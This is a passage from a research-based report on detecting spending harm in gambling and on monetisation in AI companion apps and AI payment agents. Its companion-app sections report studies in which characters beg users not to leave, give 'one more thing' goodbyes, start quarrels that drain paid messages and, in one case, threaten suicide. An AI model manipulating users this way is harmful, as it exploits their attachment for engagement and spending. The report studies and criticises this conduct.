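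Until someone runs that comparison, the safer choice is to show users how much they have spent, and to send an alert only when they are close to the limit or well above their usual spending. The amount should be in real money. Companion apps already display a balance of in-app currency, but a user who sees 400 coins remaining cannot tell how many dollars they have spent.

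## Harm detection: risk scores and phone calls to heavy spenders

Harm detection means estimating from account behaviour which customers are probably being harmed, so that the company can contact them or restrict their accounts. It is mainly meant to reach the heavy losers who seem to respond least to alerts. The risk scores researchers have checked are not very accurate. But in a large Norwegian trial, heavy gamblers gambled less for at least a year after taking a single phone call.

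### From account records to a risk score

Mentor, Norsk Rikstoto's scoring system, places each customer in one of four classes every day, from no risk to high risk. According to Tørdal and colleagues, the rating depends on trends in measures such as days played, number of bets, money lost and loss limits. *An Empirical Attempt to Operationalize Chasing Losses in Gambling*, which used data from an operator with three risk classes, reports that Mentor can also include failed deposits, high deposit limits and cancelled withdrawals, and use data from up to six months back.

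Each of these inputs is based on a guess about how losing control shows up in account records. A failed deposit may mean the customer's bank account is empty. A cancelled withdrawal means the customer decided to take money out and then changed their mind. Researchers also look for signs of chasing losses, which means gambling more to win back lost money. They can't see the motive, so they count events such as three deposits within 12 hours or a new deposit less than an hour after a bet.

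The simplest way to combine such signs is to add up points. The Senet Group, an organisation set up by British bookmakers, chose nine "markers of harm" and gave each a value from 0 to 3. A total of 8 or more triggers one of three levels of intervention. For example, a customer with 3 points for frequent deposits, 3 for failed deposits and 2 for late-night gambling would have 8 points and reach the first level.

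A machine-learning model learns the weights from data on past customers, including a label that records which of them were harmed. It finds patterns that separate the customers labelled as harmed from the rest, then gives every current customer a score. Someone still has to choose the threshold above which the company acts.

Many researchers have trained models to predict self-exclusion because operators already record it, but it is a poor substitute for harm. Auer and Griffiths (2022), in *Using artificial intelligence algorithms to predict self-reported problem gambling*, describe a study by Catania and Griffiths of customers who closed their accounts for six months. Just over half did so within a week of opening them, and a fifth within a day. A model trained on these customers would partly learn to recognise new customers who changed their minds. It would also learn to classify problem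 gamblers who never exclude themselves as unharmed. A questionnaire about gambling problems gets closer to measuring harm, but only some customers fill it in, and they may not answer honestly.

### How accurate are the scores?

Auer and Griffiths checked a risk model against the Problem Gambling Severity Index. The index has nine questions and is scored as in the Norwegian surveys, where a score of 8 or more means problem gambling. A European online casino gave them the records of 1,287 players who had answered the questions between September 2021 and February 2022. A suspicious number had answered "almost always" to all nine, so the researchers removed everyone who had rushed through the questions. That left 945 players, of whom 248 were problem gamblers.

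They trained the models on 80% of the players and tested them on the rest. The better model, a random forest, which combines the results of many decision trees, had an area under the curve (AUC) of 0.729. This means if you pick one problem gambler and one other player at random, the problem gambler will have the higher score about 73% of the time. Guessing would give 50%. Earlier studies that used questionnaires reported AUCs between 0.58 and 0.73.

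Auer and Griffiths call this high accuracy, which seems generous when about a quarter of such pairs are ranked in the wrong order. The test group was also small, about 190 people. Players found the questionnaire themselves in the site's responsible gambling section, which helps explain why 26% of them were problem gamblers. Auer works for neccton, a company that supplies risk scoring to gambling operators.

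The most useful lesson is that a rule based only on monthly spending would have missed many problem gamblers. Over 30 days, they deposited €432 on average, compared with €631 for the others, and played on fewer days, probably because 46% of them had taken a break from the site during that period, compared with 12% of the others. But problem gamblers deposited more often in each session and lost about €68 per gambling day, while the others came out about €4 ahead.

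Breaks were also among the model's strongest predictors, so it was partly identifying people who had already noticed a problem and acted on it. It might do worse at finding people who hadn't.

### Why most flags are wrong

Even a good test gives mostly false alarms when few people have the problem. Suppose 2% of a company's 100,000 customers are harmed. Its test has a sensitivity of 80%, so it flags 80% of the harmed customers, and a specificity of 90%, so it wrongly flags 10% of the others. The test would flag 1,600 harmed customers and 9,800 unharmed ones.

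| | Harmed | Not harmed | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 1,600 | 9,800 | 11,400 |
| Not flagged | 400 | 88,200 | 88,600 |
| Total | 2,000 | 98,000 | 100,000 |

Only 1,600 of the 11,400 flagged customers, or 14%, are actually harmed. The test is still informative, because that is seven times the rate among all customers.

This hypothetical test is much better than the random forest. If the scores of harmed and unharmed customers follow bell curves of equal width, an AUC of 0.73 with 90% specificity gives a sensitivity of only about 34%. The company would then find about 675 of its 2,000 harmed customers and still wrongly flag 9,800 others, so only 6% of its flags would be correct.

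A stricter threshold reduces false alarms but misses more people. With 40% sensitivity and 99% specificity, the company would flag 800 harmed customers and miss 1,200. It would also wrongly flag 980 others, so 45% of its flags would be right. The company could also screen a group in which harm is more common. If 20% of its heaviest spenders were harmed, about two thirds of the original test's flags in that group would be right.

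What the company should do with a flag depends on how bad a mistake would be. Let *B* be the benefit of acting when a customer is harmed and *C* the cost to a customer who isn't. With the original test, acting on every flag does more good than harm if:

1,600 × *B* > 9,800 × *C*

So an intervention has to help a harmed customer about six times as much as it hurts an unharmed one. A friendly message or a short phone call could easily meet that standard, since an unharmed customer loses only a few minutes. Freezing the account probably would not. For every harmed person it stopped, a freeze in a companion app would cut about six unharmed people off from a character they may be attached to.

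A company can still use severe measures if a person checks the flag first. The American bookmaker Fanatics does this with neccton's score, according to the Washington Examiner's *AI tools offer earlier detection of problem gambling*. The score moves an account up the queue for review, and staff then decide whether to send a message, look more closely or suspend the account.

How often a company checks also affects how many customers it flags. Mentor updates its ratings daily, so a customer has hundreds of chances a year to be flagged. The figures from Tørdal and colleagues imply that about 8.5% of the Norsk Rikstoto customers they studied had a moderate or high rating at least once in 2023. The study had no questionnaire answers to show how many of these people had a gambling problem. By contrast, on an average day fewer than 1% of customers of the betting company bwin had enough points on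 the Senet Group's markers to trigger an intervention.

### One phone call

The best evidence on contacting customers comes from a trial at Norsk Tipping, which looked for the people who had lost the most and used no risk model. *Reaching out to big losers leads to sustained reductions in gambling* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020) reports the 12-month results. A second paper, *Reaching Out to Big Losers* (Jonsson, Hodgins and colleagues, 2020), describes the calls and compares different types of gambler.

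The researchers drew 3,009 people from the 10,000 customers with the largest losses over the previous year, the top 0.5%. Their average age was 53, and they had lost an average of NOK 88,197 in 2016. The researchers sorted them into 1,003 groups of three people of the same sex, with similar ages and losses. Within each group, they randomly assigned one person to receive a phone call, one a letter and one no contact.

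Callers first told customers that they were among those who had lost the most money in the past year. They then asked customers to estimate their loss and offered to tell them the real figure. Jonsson, who led the trial, writes in *New research* that players typically guess between 20% and 60% of the true amount. The callers had trained in motivational interviewing, a style of counselling that draws out people's own reasons for changing. If a customer wanted to lower a loss limit or take a break, the caller helped to set it up. Calls lasted six minutes on average. The letter included as much of the same content as the format allowed.

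The trial's main measure was theoretical loss, which is what a customer would lose on average given how much they bet and on which games:

theoretical loss = amount bet × (1 − share of bets the game pays back)

Someone who bets NOK 10,000 on a casino game that pays back 96% has a theoretical loss of NOK 400, whatever they actually win or lose. Using theoretical loss removes most of the noise from luck, so changes in behaviour are easier to detect. But it doesn't measure how much money the person actually lost, and it can also fall when someone bets just as much on a game with better odds.

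| Change in theoretical loss | Phone call | Letter | No contact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Over 12 weeks | −29% | −15% | −3% |
| Over 12 months | −30% | −13% | −7% |

The 12-week figures come from a summary in *The Impact of Personalized Feedback Interventions by a Gambling Operator*. The fall among people who were not contacted shows why a comparison group matters. People selected after an unusually bad year will usually lose less afterwards, with or without an intervention.

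The 12-month figures, and the graph that shows them over time, come from a per-protocol analysis, which includes only the 596 groups in which the call took place and the letter arrived, not all 1,003 people in each arm. Norsk Tipping's callers reached 633 of the 1,003 people on their list. People who answer a call from a gambling company and agree to talk may be readier to change than people who don't, and the no-contact group wasn't filtered in this way.

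An intention-to-treat analysis avoids this problem by counting everyone in the group they were originally assigned to. In that analysis, the phone and letter groups both still did better than the no-contact group. As a rough estimate, if the call reduced theoretical loss by 23 percentage points among the 63% of people reached and had no effect on the others, the average reduction across everyone on the list would be about 15 points. This is still far larger than the effect of any alert so far among heavy gamblers.

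The letter gave customers the same kind of personal figures, so much of the difference between 30% and 13% probably came from talking to someone. A caller is harder to ignore than a letter and can change a limit on the spot. The phone group lowered their loss limits more often than the other groups. But some people may never have opened the letter, so we can't tell from the trial how much the conversation added for someone who had read the same figures.

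Calls worked better than letters for people who mainly played casino games or gambling terminals, but there was no clear difference for people who mainly bought lottery products. The callers rated 58% of the casino group as ready to change at the end of the call, compared with 26% of the lottery group. Jonsson and colleagues treat these comparisons as preliminary.

More than 93% of the participants were still customers a year later, so the calls did not drive many people away. Norsk Tipping's records cannot show whether some participants gambled more elsewhere, and the trial also did not measure debt or distress. The trial showed that a short call can reduce heavy gambling with one company for a year, in a country where every customer already had a loss limit that the caller could help them lower.

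### Calling people a system has flagged

A Swedish study comes closer to testing detection and contact together. Svenska Spel, a state-owned gambling company, phones customers who have lost more than about €9,000 in a year, or about €900 in a month if they are under 25. It also phones people whose answers to a self-test suggest a gambling problem. In *Motivational telephone intervention to risk gamblers by a state-owned gambling operator*, Hakansson, Franklin and colleagues (2024) compared 1,420 customers who took the call with 1,504 who did not answer after three attempts.

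In the next four weeks, 10% of those who took the call set or lowered a limit, compared with 5% of those not reached, and 11% excluded themselves, compared with 8%. Their theoretical losses were also lower. About 18% stopped gambling completely, compared with 15% of the others, but this difference could be due to chance.

The study wasn't randomised, and the researchers left out 241 people who answered the phone but didn't want to talk. They therefore compared people who were willing to discuss their gambling with a group that may have included people who weren't, which probably makes the calls look more effective than they were. The results are in the same direction as those of the Norwegian trial but add little to its evidence.

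Norsk Tipping still makes these calls. Its *Care calls* (2026), a summary of a conference talk in May, describes ten years of them. According to the summary, the company makes thousands of calls a year, and many end with the player taking action. The summary has no figures on how much people gambled afterwards, so the 2017 calls remain the better evidence.

A trial at Norsk Rikstoto may soon provide a more direct test. The University of Bergen's *Effects of Proactive Call to Customers of Norsk Rikstoto* registers a randomised trial among customers aged 18 to 35 whom the foundation's algorithm has rated high risk on at least five of the past 30 days. Requiring five days should exclude people who had one bad evening. Each week, the researchers will randomly assign nine people to a call and six to no call, until they have enrolled 192. They will then compare theoretical loss over the first 90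 days and the next 90. As of November 2025, the trial had not begun recruiting.

With only 192 people, the study could easily miss a modest effect. It also won't show whether the algorithm picks the right people, because everyone in it will have a high rating. A company could test that by selecting one group by score and another by heavy losses, calling a random part of each group, and comparing the effect of the calls. If the effect were similar in both groups, the company wouldn't need the score.

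### Financial checks in Britain

Betting records can't show whether someone can afford to lose. A £1,000 loss might be trivial for one customer but leave another unable to pay the rent. British regulators have therefore added checks on customers' finances.

Since February 2025, online gambling companies have had to run a "light-touch" check for signs of financial vulnerability when a customer's net deposits pass £150 in any 30 days. To ease the change, the Gambling Commission introduced the checks in August 2024 with a higher threshold of £500.

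A threshold as low as £150 catches many people who gamble without trouble. Researchers tested it on a year of bank records from 424 British gamblers who had also answered the Problem Gambling Severity Index. Two thirds of those with any sign of risk crossed the threshold, and so did nearly half of those with none. The amount that best balanced missing people at risk against flagging people who weren't was £187, though the data were compatible with anything from about £70 to £400. The best threshold fell to £39 when the researchers gave priority to catching people at risk, and rose to £717 when they gave priority to leaving everyone else alone. Choosing between those amounts is mostly a political decision about which mistake is worse. The gamblers came from an online survey panel and don't represent all British gamblers, so the exact amounts are provisional.

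Spending alone separated the two groups with an AUC of 0.66, not far below the 0.729 of the random forest, which used dozens of measurements. However, the two studies defined risk differently, so these figures can't be compared closely.

The second British check, the Financial Risk Assessment, uses information from credit reference agencies, the companies that lenders consult about borrowers. The Gambling Commission's *Commission to introduce Financial Risk Assessments in staged approach* (2026) announced in July that it would start with the largest operators and very high spending:

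| Net deposits that trigger an assessment | Aged 25 and over | Under 25 |
|---|---|---|
| First stage | Over £5,000 in 24 hours | Over £2,500 in 24 hours |
| Final stage | Over £1,000 in 24 hours or £3,000 in 90 days | Over £750 in 24 hours or £2,000 in 90 days |

The operator will receive an overall risk rating and learn whether the customer has defaults, multiple arrears, significant arrears or a debt management plan. In a pilot, the agencies could assess 97% of customers above the thresholds without asking them for anything. In *Financial risk assessments update*, Rhodes (2026) expects fewer than 3% of accounts to need an assessment even at the final stage. If the result shows financial trouble, the operator might stop sending promotions or help the customer set a deposit limit.

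The checks have not started. In mid-November, the Commission named the groups that will work out the practical details and said it would confirm the timetable for the first stage at the end of the year, according to *Gambling Commission Forms Financial Risk Check Groups* (Tupikova, 2026).

The Commission's main evidence is that high-spending customers are two to five times as likely as the wider population to have defaulted on a debt in the past year. This makes them a sensible group to check, but it doesn't mean that most of them are in financial trouble. If 3% of the population had a recent default, five times that rate would still be 15%. The assessment uses credit data to identify the customers with a recent default, so it should produce fewer false alarms than a spending threshold alone.

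A check that relies on missed payments will find people late, since someone can gamble away their savings for months before they miss one. In *Gambling financial risk assessments are good*, the charity worker Heffron (2026) argues for lower thresholds and says banks should help, because they can see what share of a person's income goes on gambling.

In July, *Data inconsistences and 'self-harm on an immense scale'* (Evans, 2026) reported gambling companies' objection that the credit agencies' data are inconsistent. Rhodes accepts that the agencies sometimes differ, but says the differences mostly lead them to understate a customer's difficulties. If so, the check will more often miss customers in difficulty than wrongly flag others. She also argues that the check will keep customers away from illegal sites, because operators will need to ask fewer of them for bank statements. That is plausible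 for customers with healthy finances, but those who fail the check and face restrictions still have a reason to move to illegal sites.

### Privacy and the temptation to misuse a score

Financial checks reveal sensitive facts to a company that profits from the customer's spending. Britain's data protection regulator said in 2023 that the law permits these checks if they are transparent and proportionate, and most of the 1,000 online gamblers in a Gambling Commission survey that November supported them. People may be less supportive of a system that reads everything in their bank account, which is much more intrusive than a credit check that returns four facts. *Will GamScore make open banking a household name for hate?* (O'Connor, 2026) describes the backlash in May against GamScore, a gambling affordability product built on bank account data.

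The privacy problem would be worse for companion apps. Their payment records resemble a gambling company's, with failed payments, repeated purchases in one session and requests to raise a limit, but users' conversations would probably reveal far more about distress. Gambling companies already use language models to look for signs of distress in customers' messages, according to the Washington Examiner. If companion companies did the same, they would be monitoring the intimate conversations that users most expect to be private. They would also lack an established questionnaire for harmful spending on which to train a risk score. They could phone or write to their heaviest spenders with their yearly total without monitoring conversations or having such a questionnaire.

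A company also has a financial reason not to look for harm. Jonsson notes that gambling companies usually treat the customers who lose the most as VIPs, and that Norsk Tipping undoubtedly loses income by calling them, at least in the short term. The trial allows a rough estimate. The 10,000 biggest losers were losing about NOK 880 million a year. If calls reached 63% of them and cut their losses by 23 percentage points more than no contact, Norsk Tipping would give up about NOK 130 million a year. A state-owned company with a duty to limit harm may accept that, but a private one probably wouldn't unless the law required it.

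The requirement has to cover what companies do after they flag a customer. In the early stages of the British scheme, the Commission will not punish operators who run an assessment and then fail to act on it, although their existing duties to protect customers still apply. This gives companies time to learn, but it also lets a reluctant company ignore the warning. A company that sets its own threshold can also avoid having to act by setting it so high that it flags hardly anyone. Regulators could make this harder by requiring companies to publish how many customers they flag, how many they contact and how much those customers spend afterwards.

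A company could also use the same score to sell more. Zahra Shakeri, a public health researcher at the University of Toronto, told the Washington Examiner that models designed to detect risky behaviour could be repurposed to find the customers who respond most to promotions. In the study of bwin's customers, those with the highest risk scores were much more likely to be among the top 1% by bets or money wagered, so a list of customers to protect would overlap with a list of the company's best customers.

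Britain will forbid operators to use the credit assessments for any commercial purpose. A similar rule for companion apps would have to cover scores that the company builds from its own data, because a user who buys extra messages whenever they are upset is both at risk and a promising target for promotions. Outsiders can't easily see how a company uses a score internally, but a regulator could compare the promotions sent to flagged customers with those sent to unflagged customers who spend similar amounts. If the flagged customers receive more, the company would need to explain why.

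## Companion apps: how the relationship is used to sell

A companion app can show users a price when they are upset, curious or reluctant to say goodbye. It does not need a risk score to reach them at these moments, because the character they care about is already in the conversation. Researchers have found that popular apps use many sales techniques that take advantage of this. Experiments also show that a character's words can keep people talking after they have decided to leave, but those experiments did not measure spending.

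### An audit of five apps

Rauh and colleagues began with a list of more than 130 companion apps. They narrowed it to apps that simulate relationships with customisable characters, and chose the five with the most users: Replika, Linky, Paradot, HiWaifu and Nomi. In November 2025, one researcher recorded a scripted walk-through of each app in three rounds. The first covered signing up and creating a character, and the second covered everything a user can reach before paying. In the third, after paying, the researcher tried the paid features and went through the steps for cancelling.

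The whole team annotated the first round, and two researchers independently annotated the other two rounds for each app. They looked for dark patterns, meaning interface designs that benefit the company while harming the user's welfare, whether or not anyone intended this.

| App | Patterns that distort information | Patterns that distort choices | Other patterns | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Replika | 26 | 24 | 13 | 63 |
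| Linky | 14 | 20 | 25 | 59 |
| HiWaifu | 14 | 21 | 18 | 53 |
| Paradot | 18 | 13 | 20 | 51 |
| Nomi | 15 | 22 | 13 | 50 |
| All five | 87 | 100 | 89 | 276 |

Some patterns distort information by hiding, delaying or misstating something the user needs to know, often the price. Paradot, for example, tells users that their character is forming memories, but those who tap to see the memories get an offer to upgrade. More than half of the patterns that distort choices present the options unequally, typically with a large "subscribe" button and a small X for declining. The "other" group includes frequent pop-up advertisements. HiWaifu plays an unskippable full-screen video every time a user opens a chat.

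The totals are a poor measure of how harmful each app is. A badly placed close button counts as much as a gambling game, and an app with more screens gives researchers more to find. The two researchers also disagreed about 11 of the 89 "other" patterns, twice the average rate of disagreement. One dispute was over whether a character's thank-you message after a purchase is manipulative. The walk-throughs were short, so the audit describes what a new user sees, when attachment to the character is presumably weakest.

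### Currency, rewards and relationship levels

Shopping sites and mobile games also use unequal buttons and late prices. Several of the companion apps' other techniques come from games too, but the apps tie them to the user's relationship with the companion.

All five apps use an in-app currency, which makes it harder to see what things cost. Suppose an app sells 500 coins for $5, and an outfit for the character costs 300 coins. The outfit seems to cost $3, but the user has to pay $5 to get it. The remaining 200 coins are too few for a second outfit, so the user has a reason to buy more coins or at least to come back.

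Replika, Linky and Paradot also give away currency the first time a user opens the app each day. Linky places this reward on its subscription page, so people who collect it are likely to see the subscription offer every day. If free and purchased coins go into the same balance, users will find it even harder to work out how much money a gift cost.

The same three apps have levels that track the user's relationship with a character. Certain actions raise the level, and higher levels unlock features such as greater "intimacy". In Paradot, users earn "relationship points". A person who has spent weeks reaching a high level has something to lose by leaving, even if they no longer enjoy the conversations.

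Linky comes closest to gambling. Its users can spend currency on "gacha" draws, named after Japanese toy vending machines, that give them a random card, which may be common or rare. It also has slot-machine mini-games. Gambling research probably applies more directly to paid random draws than to anything else these apps sell, although the prizes are cards, not money.

Replika shows the character's avatar in the background of its subscription pages. When the user buys something for the avatar, it acts pleased. Shop assistants may also smile at a sale, but few customers talk to them every night, as a user may with a companion. Some users may buy a gift mainly to please the character, and keeping to a budget could then feel like letting the character down.

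### When a quarrel leads to a paywall

*Breaking Up is Hard to Do* (Yixin Chen and Alexis Hiniker, September 2026) describes a case in which the relationship itself led to a payment. Chen and Hiniker interviewed 16 people who had started a romantic relationship with an AI as young adults. Most of them also shared parts of their chat histories in a follow-up diary study. Some used companion apps, and others used general chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude.

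One participant, a 23-year-old woman, had an AI boyfriend on an app called BIMOBIMO. When they argued, the character blocked her and she had to win him back. The app gave her a limited number of free messages a day. "When you're arguing, you'll use up your limits really fast," she said, and then she had to pay for more.

In the earlier example of present bias, a quarrel might change her decision. Suppose more messages are worth 18 to her on an ordinary evening. The later cost of 30 feels like 21, so she stops and waits for tomorrow's free messages. During a quarrel, waiting means leaving things unresolved overnight. If this makes the messages worth 25 to her, she pays. The real cost is still 30, so a day earlier she would have decided against the purchase, even knowing the quarrel was coming. A limit could hold her to that decision, but it would also leave her in the middle of the quarrel.

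Chen and Hiniker's relationship-based deceptive patterns use a person's impulse to care for a relationship. A daily message limit does not do this on its own, but it becomes part of such a pattern when a character starts a quarrel and the user pays for more messages to make peace.

Simpler patterns of this kind existed before AI companions. In "confirmshaming", a website words the button for declining an offer to make the user feel they are disappointing someone. In other apps, an on-screen character urges the user to do something. An AI companion can generate the same kind of appeal using information it has about the user.

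There is no evidence that BIMOBIMO designed the quarrels to sell messages. A language model playing a jealous boyfriend may start arguments because jealous boyfriends do so in the fiction it was trained on. But a company that profits from quarrels has little reason to prevent them. A regulator with access to the chat records could check whether characters start more arguments with users who pay for extra messages than with subscribers who have unlimited messages.

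Other participants described behaviour that would also use up messages. One woman's companion kept asking whether she really loved him, however often she said yes. When a student told his companion that he was tired of studying, it said it was worried he would stop talking to it once his life improved. In the most extreme case, a character threatened to kill itself if the user left.

These accounts show that such things happen, but not how often. The study had only 16 participants, and the researchers had approached some of them because they had posted publicly about their relationships. Participants also chose which conversations to share.

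### Goodbyes that keep people talking

Rauh and colleagues told each character that they were about to unsubscribe and delete the app. Nomi's character wrote "Wait, please don't go!" and Replika's asked why they wanted to cancel "our chats". HiWaifu's reply was slightly guilt-inducing but ended with the character walking away. Each of these was a single message. The apps' menus can contain similar appeals. *The AI Genie Phenomenon and Three Types of AI Chatbot Addiction* (Shen, Huang and colleagues, 2026) reports that Character.AI's account-deletion screen warned users that they would lose "the love that we shared".

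In *Emotional Manipulation by AI Companions*, Julian De Freitas and two colleagues studied goodbyes more systematically. They had a chatbot pose as a user on six apps and say goodbye after four exchanges, then recorded the character's reply. They did this 200 times for each app. In five of the apps, an average of 37.4% of replies were manipulative, ranging from 13.5% in Chai to 59% in PolyBuzz. The sixth app, Flourish, produced none. It is a wellness app owned by a public benefit corporation, and it was the only one of the six that sold no premium extras at the time. Its business model may explain the difference, but one app is too few to tell.

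The researchers then tested whether such replies keep people chatting. They had 1,161 American adults talk for 15 minutes with a companion chatbot built for the study and then say goodbye. The chatbot gave one of six replies, chosen at random. Participants could leave at once or keep chatting for up to ten more minutes.

| Reply to the goodbye | Average time before leaving | Average messages sent | Effect size for messages |
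|---|---|---|---|
| Neutral farewell | 16 seconds | 0.2 | Comparison group |
| Says it has one more thing to tell the user | 98 seconds | 3.6 | 1.31 |
| "Grabs" the user's arm and refuses to let go | 63 seconds | 1.6 | 0.61 |
| Complains that the user hasn't answered | 55 seconds | 1.5 | 0.67 |
| Says the user is leaving too soon | 43 seconds | 1.0 | 0.53 |
| Says it needs the user and begs them to stay | 42 seconds | 0.9 | 0.43 |

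The effect size is the difference from the neutral farewell, divided by the typical spread between participants. Researchers usually call 0.5 medium and 0.8 large, so the first manipulative reply had a very large effect, but it kept people for less than a minute and a half longer. Some of the effect is also to be expected, because anyone who hears that there is "one more thing" is likely to ask what it is, while a neutral farewell needs no answer.

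The researchers read 250 conversations in which participants kept writing after saying they were leaving. In about 75% of them, the participant said again that they were leaving. About 43% of participants replied politely, some apparently to avoid hurting the chatbot's feelings. The extra messages seemed to come from curiosity or anger, and enjoyment did not explain them.

In another experiment, with 1,160 people, the "one more thing" reply worked equally well after five minutes of conversation and after fifteen. So its effect does not depend on attachment, and we can learn little from the experiments about people who have been talking to the same character for a year. Begging might work much better on them than it did on people new to the character.

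Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025) used a method better suited to studying attachment. They adjusted a language model's internal workings in small steps to make it seek a relationship more or less strongly. According to Rauh and colleagues, the study found that people felt more distress at separation when the AI was more relationship-seeking. A company that makes its characters seek closeness may therefore make it harder for users to accept any limit that ends a conversation.

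Market pressure is unlikely to remove the reply that is best at keeping people from leaving. In De Freitas's last experiment, 1,137 people read a reply from a fictional app and rated how likely they would be to stop using it, on a scale of 0 to 100. The average was 46 for a neutral farewell, 74 for the arm-grabbing reply and 70 for begging. "One more thing", the reply that kept people longest, averaged 43, so it put people off no more than a neutral farewell did. HBS AI Institute's *The Prompt* (2026), a summary of the research, reports that people who suspect manipulation respond less to the curiosity, so there may be some defence against it.

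Participants in these experiments had nothing to buy, so none of the experiments measured purchases. Longer conversations could increase spending in an app that charges for messages, but nobody can estimate the increase from 82 extra seconds. An app company could measure it by removing manipulative goodbyes for a random half of its users and comparing what the two halves spend over the next few months. Replika could run the same kind of test on the avatar on its subscription pages. Companies often test different versions of a payment page, so some may already have results that a regulator could ask for.

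### What users gain

Companions also help people. Stanford Social Innovation Review describes five experiments by De Freitas and other colleagues in which lonely people felt less lonely after using a companion chatbot. In that research, 314 people talked to a companion for 15 minutes a day for a week. The researchers built the companion on a general language model, so the benefit did not depend on gifts, levels or random draws. A company could probably drop its most manipulative sales techniques without making its product much less comforting.

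Some customers think their spending is worthwhile. A 20-year-old man in Chen and Hiniker's study said his companion understood what it was like to be autistic in a family that didn't accept it. Talking to it helped his mental health, and he said, "I really do think the $40 is worth it." He had also tried to leave one of his apps, Kindroid, but went back because the characters seemed so lifelike. He may be right about the $40 and still have trouble controlling his use. A self-chosen limit of $40 would let him keep the companion and protect him from spending more on a bad night.

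A relationship with an AI can have benefits, but it may harm users' other relationships. According to Chen and Hiniker, a randomised experiment by Jiang and colleagues, *Love, Actually?* (2026), found that for some groups, a relationship with an AI takes time and energy away from relationships with people. In PsyPost's *The hidden cost of artificial empathy*, one user reports that their stress has almost disappeared, and another reports having hardly any time left to see friends.

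A spending limit does little to prevent lost time. Someone with an unlimited subscription can stay well within a $20 budget and still spend every evening talking to a character. If an app charges for messages, a spending limit also restricts time, but only after the free messages run out.

### How much people spend

To set a sensible spending ceiling, a regulator would need to know how unevenly a companion app's customers spend. Suppose an app has 1,000 paying customers who spend $10,000 a month in total. If they all pay $10, a ceiling of $50 changes nothing. But if their spending is as concentrated as losses at Norsk Tipping, where the top 1% of losing customers accounted for 17.9% of the total, the top ten pay an average of about $179 each, and a $50 ceiling would cut their bills by almost three quarters.

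The five-app audit, the interviews and the farewell experiments contain no figures on how spending is distributed among users or how many users get into debt. Rauh and colleagues cite a news report's forecast that companion apps would take in $120 million in 2025, but that total doesn't show how much individual users spend.

Data on how people use the apps only hint at how spending is spread across users. De Freitas found in an earlier study that about half of Replika's users have a romantic relationship with their companion, according to Harvard Gazette's *‘I exist solely for you, remember?’* (2025). *The Arc of Artificial Romance* (2026) notes that in the survey where 15% of young adults with partners regularly used a romantic chatbot, another 20% to 30% had at least experimented with one. A small group of committed users could plausibly provide most of the revenue, but fixed-price subscriptions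 would make spending more even than it is in gambling.

App reviews contain some evidence of regret. Rauh and colleagues collected 13,984 Google Play reviews of the five apps and searched them for complaints that matched the problems in their audit. Some customers said they couldn't find out what a subscription included or how to cancel it. One Nomi customer complained that the promised features still didn't work "after it took my money". These people regret what they got for their money, which is a different problem from spending more than they had planned. Clear prices and refunds would help them more than a spending limit. The researchers read only the closest matches for each problem, so the reviews can't show how common any complaint is.

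### Does "addiction" fit?

Some users say they are addicted to their companions. Researchers often judge such claims against six components of addiction proposed by Mark Griffiths, who co-wrote several of the gambling studies described earlier. In his model, the activity dominates a person's thoughts (salience), changes their mood and interferes with the rest of their life (conflict). The person needs more of it over time (tolerance), feels bad without it (withdrawal) and tries to cut down but fails (relapse).

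Shen and colleagues found most of these in 334 Reddit posts and comments by people who described their own chatbot use as addictive. Of the 197 that mentioned symptoms, 55% described salience, 32% conflict, 23% relapse and 19% withdrawal. The researchers did not find tolerance in the usual sense of needing more and more time. Instead, people used chatbots for more purposes or kept several conversations going at once. The most common type of problem was role-play in fictional worlds (125 cases), followed by emotional attachment to a companion (86).

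These percentages do not apply to chatbot users in general, because the researchers searched for posts about addiction. Nobody examined the writers or checked their stories. The posts do show that some people believe chatbot use has seriously disrupted their lives, though the study can't show how many. This partly answers critics cited in the study, who say there is too little evidence of such disruption.

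*Frictionless Love* (Agarwal, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) is a larger study with a looser definition of addiction. The researchers used a language model to search 248,830 Reddit posts, most of them from a forum about Replika, then extract 8,207 interactions with companions and label possible signs of addiction in them. Mood changes were the most common sign. The researchers also found signs of disruption to daily life in 25% of interactions where the AI acted as a coach, so these signs are not confined to romance.

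One of the study's examples shows how little it takes to count as a sign of addiction. A user wrote that after sending their AI partner a picture of a burrito, they were blushing and "completely distracted at work". The researchers count this as two signs, salience and mood modification. Many people in the first weeks of a human romance would meet the same standard. Human annotators mostly agreed with the model's labels in a small sample, but this only shows that the model applied the definitions as intended. Agarwal and colleagues acknowledge that the signs are not a diagnosis.

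De Freitas prefers to explain these bonds through attachment science, according to HBS AI Institute's *The Attachment Science Behind AI Companions*. This fits some of the evidence better than addiction does. When Replika removed erotic role-play, users described something like grief, which people also feel when they lose a partner and which need not be a symptom of addiction. But attachment alone doesn't explain why someone would keep deleting and reinstalling an app.

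"Addiction" therefore seems a fair description of what some users report, but the evidence does not establish a disorder or show that one is common. Neither Reddit study measured spending or debt, so neither can show whether users who feel addicted also spend the most. The case for a spending limit doesn't depend on whether users are addicted, because people who aren't addicted can also spend more than they planned.

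The reports of relapse matter for how a spending limit works. In Shen and colleagues' data, 28 people had tried to cut down or stop, often by deleting the app or their account, and only 13 found it helpful. One user wrote, "Whenever I delete the app, I just redownload it." If an app stored the limit only on the phone, reinstalling the app could erase it. Linking the limit to the user's payment account would prevent this and make it harder to escape the limit by opening a second account with the same app.

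## AI agents that pay: spending caps on delegated purchases

Linking a limit to a payment account matters even more once a chatbot can pay from that account. AI agents, which are systems that carry out tasks with little supervision, can now complete purchases as well as suggest them. Payment companies have built caps on what an agent can spend on a task. These caps stop an agent from spending more than its user approved, but they generally don't stop the user from approving another purchase a minute later.

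### The pause at the checkout

Online buyers traditionally had to look at the total, enter card details and press a button, and could change their mind at any step. In the earlier example of present bias, buying during the conversation felt better than not buying by 4. If the nuisance of entering card details subtracts 5 from that, the user gives up. If the chatbot can already pay and needs only a fingerprint scan, which subtracts perhaps 1, the user buys. Stored cards and app stores had already removed much of this nuisance, so agents will change less for people who pay that way.

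A checkout may restrain spending in the same way as the Dutch rule that gamblers must contact the operator to get a higher deposit limit, though this is an inference from gambling.

An agent can also pay when the user isn't there. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* describes AP2, a payment system for agents that Google announced in 2025. It gives the example of a user who asks an agent to buy a pair of shoes when the price drops below $100. The user approves the purchase once, and the agent might pay days later.

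Letting an agent make purchases doesn't necessarily lead to more regret. If the agent buys only what the user approved in a calm moment the day before, the purchase still follows that calm decision. So the timing of the user's approval matters more than whether the user is at the checkout.

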